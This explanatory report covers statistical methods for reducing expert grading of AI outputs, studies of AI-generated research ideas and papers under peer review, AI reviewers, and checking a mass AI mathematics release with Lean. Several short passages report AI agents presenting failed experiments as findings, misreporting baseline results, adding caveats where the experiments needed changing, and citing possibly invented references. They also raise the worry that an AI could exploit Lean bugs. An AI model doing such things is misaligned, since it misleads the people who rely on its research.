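| Expert labels | 100 | about 43 |
| Cost of grading | $10,000 | about $4,700 |

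The plan cuts the grading bill by about half but needs 653 more answers. Even at $200 a task, roughly what a question in Humanity's Last Exam cost in prizes, writing 653 tasks would cost about $130,000. The plan therefore makes sense only if the tasks already exist or can be used for many systems.

Grading costs less if experts concentrate on answers where the model is likely to be wrong. To save the most, the chance of sending an answer to an expert should be proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that answer, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose in the last example D is 4% of V on half of the answers and 76% on the other half, still averaging 40%. Experts should then see about 2% of the first half and 8% of the second. The cost falls to about 35% of the experts-only price, compared with 47% when the answers experts see are chosen at random.

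Every answer must have some chance of being graded by an expert. If experts grade even 2% of the answers that look easy, the model's mistakes on those answers show up in the sample, and the weighting corrects for how rarely experts grade them.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of user comparisons. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points. However, the "expert" was a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each comparison. The cheap grader was a small model trained to predict those votes, and a human professional's grades are probably much harder to predict.

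The method also needs an estimate of how often the cheaper grader is wrong before it can set the sampling rate. In that experiment, the estimate came from comparisons of other models, which is realistic for a test that has already been used on several systems. For a new test, Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive grader label the first 200 examples. The gains were smaller, and 200 labels is more than the budgets of many expert-graded tests allow. Targeting the hard answers often added little to random selection because the cheaper grader estimated its own uncertainty poorly.

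A leaderboard can also choose which systems to compare. In October 2026, the margin of error on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote between two answers, meant that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested a remedy on ten models, with 10,000 simulated human votes per trial. When they chose pairs at random, they could identify the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding model grades on 30,000 more prompts raised it to 74%. They also prove that if people's preferences are partly unpredictable, the platform has to keep sampling human votes on each pair at a steady rate to avoid losing precision, however good the model grader is.

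### The factor-of-two limit

The systems that most need expert grading are new ones that may be better than any available model grader. Dorner and colleagues studied how many expert grades model grades can save in this case. They assume that each answer passes or fails, that experts grade a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased without any knowledge of how the grader's mistakes depend on the question. Their main assumption is that the grader agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the system passes. They prove that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so even unlimited model grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

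Suppose 90 of a system's 100 answers are good, and the model grading them makes at least ten mistakes. If the model catches x of the ten bad answers, it misses 10 − x, so it must also fail at least x good ones. At least half of the answers it fails are then good. In the best case, it fails 20 answers, including all ten bad ones. Experts still have to check what share of those 20 are bad, and that share may be different for the next system. In this best case, the squared correlation between the model's grades and the experts' grades (ρ²) is 0.44, so using the model's grades reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most 44%.

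The same reasoning gives a lower limit when failures are more common. If the system fails on a share f of the answers, the best possible saving is

(1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f)).

The saving approaches one half only when failures are rare. If 60% of the system's answers pass and the grader is no more accurate than the system, the saving is at most 17%.

The theorem does not apply to a test that the system mostly fails. If a system passes on 20% of the answers, a grader that fails every answer agrees with the experts 80% of the time, so it counts as "better" than the system, but it saves no expert grades. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that no agreement rate below 100% guarantees a saving. For a system that passes 90% of the time, a grader that fails a random tenth of the answers agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no average bias, but it saves nothing because its grades are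 unrelated to theirs.

They checked the limit on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (chat answers that experts compared in pairs). On MMLU, model grades more than doubled the value of a label only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, model grades never doubled it, though they came close for some systems. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain was still less than twofold for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly more than twofold for the weaker Llama 3 70B.

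These models are all at least two years old, and current graders are far better. But the systems they grade have also improved, and the theorem depends only on how the graders compare with those systems.

### Graders that escape the limit

The limit applies when grading is about as hard as doing the task, but grading is often easier. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to a grader that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, and find that the gain can be as large as a factor of 2/ε. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, each expert label could be worth up to four, which would reduce the number needed by up to 75%.

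Rubrics and reference solutions can give a grader this advantage. A model that could not replicate a research paper may still be able to tell whether someone else's code meets a single requirement in a rubric. Tools can help too. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes graders that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of judging only from the text provided. Such a grader could look up the theorems that a proof cites, which would have exposed one of the false proofs in First Proof's second batch. Longer reasoning can also help if it reduces the grader's mistakes.

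These improvements raise ρ, but the share of labels saved is still at most about ρ², and disagreements among the experts still limit ρ. The grader in the Chinese legal test, LEXRUBRIC, had detailed criteria and a kappa of 0.59 with the experts. Arawjo's simulations suggest that this corresponds to a ρ² of nearly 0.4, so the grader would still save less than half of the labels on those criteria.

Another way around the limit is to assume something about the grader's mistakes. The legal grader in the first example passes 95% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If those rates are known from earlier systems, and the grader passes 69% of a new system's answers, the true pass rate is

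(0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%.

This needs no new expert labels, but it is risky. If the new system's bad answers are more persuasive and the grader catches only 60% of them, the grader will pass 73% of all answers. The formula will then give 66% instead of the correct 60%, with no sign of the error. Experts can measure the rates again for each system, but Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference uses the same labels to give a more precise estimate in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a compromise that builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of answers.

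A builder can also ignore the model grades where they are unhelpful. For example, a model that gives longer answers higher grades may favor better answers on research questions but worse ones on simple questions. These effects can cancel, so that model and expert grades have zero correlation overall and the model grades don't reduce the number of expert grades needed. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a similar case in which using only half of the predictions reduces the variance by up to 16%. The builder first has to learn which half to use, which also requires expert grades.

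### Measured savings and small samples

Arawjo's simulations show how much of the theoretical gain remains in practice. Each used 1,000 model-graded items and far fewer human labels. The table shows how many human labels used alone would be as informative as one used with the model grades.

| Squared correlation, ρ² | Theory | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | as low as 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | about 1.5 |
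| 0.6 | 2.5 | about 2.3 |

Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a model grader if ρ² is below 0.2. By that standard, GDPval's grader, with a ρ² of about 0.1, would not be worth using.

The correction can still be valuable when it saves few labels, because it prevents false conclusions. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer tests whether new instructions improve an AI system's written feedback, using simulated data in which the true improvement is 1.5 points out of 25. The model grader gives longer answers higher grades, and the new instructions make the feedback shorter, so the raw grades on 60 items show no improvement. With human labels on 15 items from each version, the corrected estimate is 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

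Fifteen labels is about the minimum. The best weight λ depends on the correlation, which has to be estimated from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when a badly estimated weight does more harm than good. If grades follow a bell curve, adding model grades to n expert labels makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation is above

1 / √(n − 2).

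The correlation must be above 0.24 with 20 labels and above 0.5 with six. The earlier claim that a tuned weight never hurts is true only for large samples, but builders most want to save labels when they have few.

Small samples also make the result look more certain than it is, because the same labels are used both to choose the weight and to measure the remaining error. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates. This removes the bias but makes the weight less accurate, so with 20 labels the model grades help only if the correlation is above 0.35.

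Gao and colleagues found a related problem in comparisons of two systems. With few labels, the standard significance test can too often report a difference where there is none. They suggest a permutation test instead. If two systems are equally good, each difference in their scores is as likely to favor one as the other. A computer therefore randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is as large as the real one. This test is less likely to miss its intended error rate, but it detects fewer real differences and assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average.

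Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each system. Each First Proof batch has only ten problems, so experts can produce at most ten labels per system even if they grade every solution. That is too few for the correction, so they have to read them all.

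## How do experts judge research ideas and papers produced by AI?

Reviewers usually ask whether research is new, sound and significant. If nobody has carried out the idea yet, they also ask whether it is feasible. First Proof's referees mainly had to decide whether a proof was right, but a paper can be correct and still not be worth publishing.

No program can answer these questions reliably. Suppose an AI-written paper describes a new way of prompting a language model and reports that it raises accuracy by three points. A program can rerun the code and confirm the gain, but it can't determine whether an older method would have done as well in a fair comparison, or whether anyone needs the improvement. A literature search can find similar papers, but a person has to decide whether the differences matter.

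### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI research ideas in a blind review. For the human ideas, 49 researchers who study language processing each wrote one idea for a new prompting method. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas were due another $1,000.

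Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough proposals on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model ranked these, and the researchers took 49 of the top-ranked ones, matching the mix of topics among the human ideas. Chenglei Si also picked 49 AI ideas by hand. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, human and AI, in one style, so that style would not reveal to reviewers which ideas came from AI.

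The 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 reviews. Each review took about 32 minutes and paid $25. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the ideas the AI ranked highest averaged 5.64, and the hand-picked AI ideas averaged 5.81. The overall scores were closer, at 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34 in the same order. The difference in overall score between the human ideas and the AI-ranked ones is small enough to be due to chance.

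The human writers may not have given their best. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether one group's best and worst ideas were also the other's. They matched 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For finished papers, the same measure was 66.0% at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for a set of papers at ICLR 2024. (NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main conferences in machine learning.)

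The reviewers mostly rewarded ideas that would be exciting if they worked. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10).

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested which ideas worked by having other researchers carry them out. Of 66 recruits, 43 finished their projects, 24 on AI ideas and 19 on human ones. Each recruit chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether it came from an AI or a human. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the method. The work took 103 hours on average and paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. A new group of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews, spending 52.5 minutes on each.

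| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost almost two points overall once the projects were carried out, while the human ideas lost about 0.6. The difference between those drops is statistically significant. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead is not significant. The AI ideas therefore lost their advantage, but it is less clear that the human ideas were better.

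The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. In the first round, several wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. In the second round they could see the results, and one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", had done little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that nobody had thought about when reading the proposal.

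Some of the drop could come from how people carried out the ideas. Six AI proposals called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. People also spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours against 113 for the human ideas, though reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both. The ideas covered only prompting, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model, so current systems may well propose better ones.

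The two studies also show how much longer research takes to do than to judge. Each finished project had about 4.2 reviews, or

4.2 × 52.5 minutes ≈ 3.7 hours

of reviewing, compared with 103 hours of work, a ratio of 28 to 1. Reviewing a proposal took little more than an hour in total, but the scores from that hour correlated only weakly with the scores after the work was done. A laboratory that used such reviews to choose ten ideas out of 100 might not have done much better than by drawing lots.

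### AI-written papers in peer review

AI systems now also run experiments and write papers, and some developers have sent these papers to real reviewers. How well the papers do depends heavily on who selects them and how well the reviewers know the research question.

The best-known case is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organizers' permission. People filtered the system's output at each stage, choosing papers that fit the workshop's theme and had working code and correct formatting, but they did not edit the text. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team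 withdrew it as planned.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own researchers judged none of the system's three papers good enough for it. They also listed common faults in the system's work, including code that does not implement the paper's main idea, inaccurate citations and duplicate figures.

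Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

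Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI to be the main author of every paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that human co-authors submitted 253 complete papers and that three AI models reviewed them all. Human experts reviewed only the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6, and the organizers accepted 48 of those. No expert reviewed the other 174, so it is unclear how many good papers the models rejected.

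For 23.3% of the submissions, the authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. These papers made up 14.9% of those accepted, or about seven, though *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the system behind one of them, gives the number as five. If seven were accepted, the acceptance rate was about 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest.

Some of the AI reviewers praised papers too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it included only the favorable results. Reviewers rarely have time to look up every reference, so the organizers used a program to check them. It flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the submissions.

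In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by keeping everything their system produced. The system, also called FARS and built by the company Analemma, wrote 166 machine learning papers. Volunteers reviewed 140 of them in March and April 2026, with about two reviews per paper. They found some strong papers, but also weak methods, overly narrow experiments and problems with research integrity. The reviewers did not accept or reject papers, so there is no acceptance rate. Two of the named reviewers had also helped develop the system.

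With human help, AI-written work can pass a normal review. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an AI system whose developers used it for parts of a project on training neural networks. They checked and edited the paper thoroughly and submitted only that one to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, where outside reviewers accepted it as a talk. This is evidence that AI is a useful research tool, but it doesn't show how good the paper would have been without the editing.

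Kirgis and colleagues chose reviewers who knew the research question unusually well. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, and gave each question to an AI agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model Claude Opus 4.8, and extra money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were conference reviewers.

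The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had tested promising hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as findings. Each agent stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same way.

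Newer models did not do much better on a stricter test. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents, including one running Claude Fable 5, worked on 15 open research problems. None of the 135 submissions met the domain scientist's standard. A submission fails if it misses a single requirement. Agents running openly available models met 44% to 53% of the requirements specific to each problem. Fifteen submissions misreported the results of the older methods used for comparison, an error that a reviewer who reads only the paper could easily miss.

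### How reliable is an acceptance?

Peer review is a noisy measure of quality even without AI. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021 (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they have half of those in common. They then disagree on 25 papers, so they agree 75% of the time. Two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore only

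(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33,

slightly less than among the physicians in HealthBench. A single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good, whoever wrote it. A comparison of acceptance rates over many papers would say more, if the developer reported every submission.

Conferences also have far more papers to review than they did in 2021. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before. AAAI recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process, nearly three times as many as before. Submissions per committee member fell from about 1.6 to 1.1, but a committee that nearly triples in a year has to take in many less experienced reviewers. The 22,977 papers that entered full review each had at least two human reviews in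 the first phase. If each review took 52.5 minutes, the time Si's reviewers spent on a four-page paper, two reviews per paper would take about 40,000 hours in total.

AI papers that take little effort to produce could add to reviewers' workload. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that people could flood a conference with such papers while its acceptance rate stays the same. If a conference accepts 25% of submissions, adding 2,000 worthless papers to 10,000 genuine ones raises the number accepted from 2,500 to 3,000. If reviewers reject all the worthless papers, a genuine paper's chance of acceptance rises from 25% to 30%.

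Editors can sometimes catch authors who have not done the work by asking about it. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who asked authors basic questions, such as what a symbol in their paper stood for. Some could not answer. This is quicker than a full review, but it only tests whether the authors understand the paper, and an AI-written paper could be right even if they don't.

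Rules on AI authorship have limited what reviewers can learn from open submissions. In 2025 almost all journals and conferences refused to credit an AI as an author, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). This gave researchers a reason to hide how much AI had done. Bianchi and colleagues note that most venues also barred AI reviewers, though some human reviewers used AI anyway. AAAI, however, gave every paper in full review an official AI review. Authorship has changed less at established conferences. In the ALIFE paper, for example, the human authors took responsibility for all of the work and described the AI as a tool.

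### Can AI reviewers help?

AAAI's trial is the largest test so far. The system, built on a leading language model, checked each paper in five stages, with access to a code interpreter and web search. It then criticized and revised its own review. It finished all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each. The reviews were clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest advantage was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for finding technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical mistakes. About 49% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.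 The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The trial did not save reviewing time, because the AI reviews were added to the human ones.

Kim and colleagues looked at individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. In their study, 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, important and well supported. On a measure that combines all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will probably leave out the minor ones. All 82 papers were eventually published, so this comparison can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognize a bad paper.

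Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human reviewers, because two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. The scientists also found 16 weaknesses typical of the AI reviewers, including poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions and losing track of material spread over several files.

Checking an AI review takes time too. The scientists spent about 9.5 minutes per criticism, so an average AI review with 4.2 criticisms would take about 40 minutes to check. That is not much less than the 52.5 minutes Si's reviewers needed to write a review. A normal reader would be quicker, because the scientists also had to rate each criticism and comment on it.

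AI reviewers are less useful for deciding which papers to accept, because they are too lenient. Lu and colleagues built one that predicted ICLR decisions in 2025 with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 66%. They calculate the same figure for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. But the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the human reviewers accepted only 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected. The AI reviewer also rejected 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52% for the humans.

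If such a reviewer judged 100 papers, of which a conference would accept 32, it would accept about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so more than half of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference rejected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that another AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own.

High scores from AI reviewers are hard to interpret. In *ScientistTwo*, Pfister (2026) reports that AI reviewers rated papers from a fully automatic research system higher on average than human papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. But the system improves its drafts through simulated peer review, so it may have learned what AI reviewers rate highly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty. Such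 reviews would favor a well-executed paper with nothing new in it.

But AI reviewers are not always generous. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), they considered five AI-written papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The feedback included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text when they needed to change the experiments instead.

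### What waits for people and what waits for experiments

An experiment can show whether a method works, sometimes without anyone reviewing the idea first. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a program turned AI-generated ideas into code, ran the code on many processors at once, and used the results to guide the next round. Within ten rounds, the search found a method for improving a trained model that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method. It also found a way to train a small language model in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. Computing power limits the speed of this process, so a laboratory with more processors can test more ideas at once.

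This works because the researchers had chosen a measure to improve and trusted it. For the same reason, automatic execution could have exposed many of the disappointing AI ideas in Si's second study before any reviewer read a paper about them. It would have helped less with complaints about missing comparisons or unsuitable measures, because a program runs only the comparisons and measures it is given.

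Judging soundness requires experiments to supply the evidence and a person who knows the field to decide whether it supports the claim. AI reviewers can already find many of the technical errors. They are less reliable at judging novelty, which requires knowing the literature well enough to recognize an old idea under a new name.

AI is also changing how the time spent doing research compares with the time spent reviewing it. In Si's study, people spent 28 times as long on the research as on the reviewing. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had six days for each project. They say they could study only two papers because grading at this depth also takes experts days. If an agent could do one of Si's projects in five hours, the same 3.7 hours of reviewing would be more than 40% of the total time.

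A result's significance takes the longest to judge. Reviewers can guess whether it will matter, but no one knows until other researchers have tried building on it, and adding reviewers or processors can't speed that up much.

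## What happens when AI produces results faster than experts can check them?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected first responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One came from Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cares about at least 13 of the problems and expected it to take months to check and digest the proofs of those alone.

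### The October release

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarized the release as it stood on 10 October. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It presented full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

About 42% of the problems came with a complete formal proof in Lean, which a computer can check. The share of papers with one was smaller because there are about two papers per problem. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted formal proofs for 162 of the 722 papers, or 22%. The other 560 needed human readers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

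On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawn and repaired papers make up 2.4% of the release. The true share of faulty papers is probably higher, because specialists could not have read most of them in four days.

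Errors can spread because the papers build on each other. One 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the release. Suppose each of the three papers has an independent 5% chance of a fatal error. The chance that all three are sound is then

0.95³ ≈ 86%,

so a reader who finds no fault in the main paper still can't rely on its conclusion without checking the other two.

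Mathematicians chose for themselves which papers to read, going to the problems in their own fields, and some published guides for colleagues. The *OpenAI Math Collection* sorts 188 of the papers, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks the results that have formal proofs. Letting mathematicians choose brings in readers quickly, but a famous conjecture will attract many and an obscure one perhaps none.

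At First Proof's rate of about 1.5 referee-days per solution, 560 papers would take 840 referee-days, or 28 working days for a panel of 30. This estimate is optimistic, because First Proof chose problems with short human proofs, while one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

### How a Lean check works

A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean by defining the objects involved, stating the theorem, and dividing the argument into steps so small that each one follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved. A program called the kernel checks every step. It rejects the proof if the argument depends on a wrong sign or leaves a gap that a written proof would cover with "by standard arguments".

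Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. More exactly, the check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). A reader therefore has to look at the list of axioms, which a computer can produce, in case the proof assumes something it should have shown.

Until recently, translating a research proof into Lean took too long to help with a backlog. Lee's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a difficult proof. A large team finished it in July 2022. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing several research results with collaborators in two or three weeks. Formalizing one of them, Armstrong's own 145-page paper, took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines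 of code.

At 40 hours each, formalizing all 560 papers would take 22,400 hours, or a little over nine days with 100 running at once. But Armstrong's examples come from one part of analysis, and Lean's shared library, Mathlib, may have fewer of the definitions and theorems that other fields need. Epoch AI left some problems out of Lean partly because it is hard to predict how much work formalizing an unknown solution will take. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

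Epoch AI also worries about bugs in Lean that an AI system might exploit. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because a false proof would pass both programs only if they made the same mistake. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the check of the 199-page paper.

### What the check leaves to people

A valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero, forgets to exclude zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof that the formal statement is false. By contrast, an extra assumption makes a theorem too easy to prove, as has happened with contest problems. A discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022) concerns a formal version of a 1961 Olympiad problem that was weaker than the original, so a system could prove it without solving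 the actual problem.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this is much less work than reading the proofs. The 199-page paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistake.

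OpenAI's August release includes a list of twelve main results, with the location of each formal statement and the axioms its proof uses, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader can check those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The list also describes the translation as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had reviewed it but humans had not.

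Checking a statement is harder when its objects are not yet in Mathlib, because the formalizer has to write new definitions and an expert has to read those too. If the definitions are wrong, the theorem does not prove the intended result. If checking takes an expert two hours per paper, which is a guess, the 162 formalized papers would take 324 hours, or less than two working days for thirty experts. Language models can help by comparing written statements with formal ones, but *From Solvers to Research* cautions that a high score from such a model does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

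People also have to decide whether a result matters, whether it credits earlier work, and what others can learn from it. For example, on 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

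Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the missing credit, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea first. Finding the omission takes someone who knows the literature and can recognize an argument in a new form. The result's significance also needs explaining. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions for which a foundation offers $1 million each, but not the half about the "mass gap".

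The experts took no more than about five weeks, which is fast for a result this important. Most results will not get the same attention. Assigning five experts to each of the 372 problems in the earlier release would require 1,860 assignments, many of them for the same few specialists.

How much others can learn from a proof depends partly on how well it is written. Wilton found that OpenAI's papers "vary wildly" in quality, and OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. Specialists can still find ideas in them. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who responded in *Proofs and Prompts*, noticed a connection between two solutions that a Lean certificate would not have revealed. The problems seemed unrelated, but both solutions used a favorite technique, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field.

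### Checking a written proof in small blocks

Models can look for errors in proofs that nobody has formalized, but they have been unreliable at this. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a Gemini system good enough for an Olympiad gold medal graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. One difficulty is length, because a model that reads a whole proof at once has to keep track of what each earlier step did and did not establish.

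Pseudo-formalization makes a proof easier to check without translating it into Lean. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks in ordinary mathematical English. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and lists the earlier blocks it uses. These references cannot be circular. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the earlier ones are correct, and a final step filters out objections that aren't serious enough to count. The whole check can be run several times, with a proof accepted only if it passes every time.

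In one Olympiad solution, an early block showed that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later block used this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That does not follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The model found the error when given the two blocks side by side.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on FirstProofGradingBench, which uses proofs from First Proof's second batch and treats the human referees' reports as the answer key. Recall is the share of the referees' errors that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's objections that matched one of those errors. The table compares a single run of each method, both using GPT-5.5. The numbers of errors and false alarms are estimates calculated from the published rates.

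| Method | Recall | Precision | Errors found (of 24) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof | 0.54 | 0.76 | 13 | 4 |
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 | 16 | 5 |

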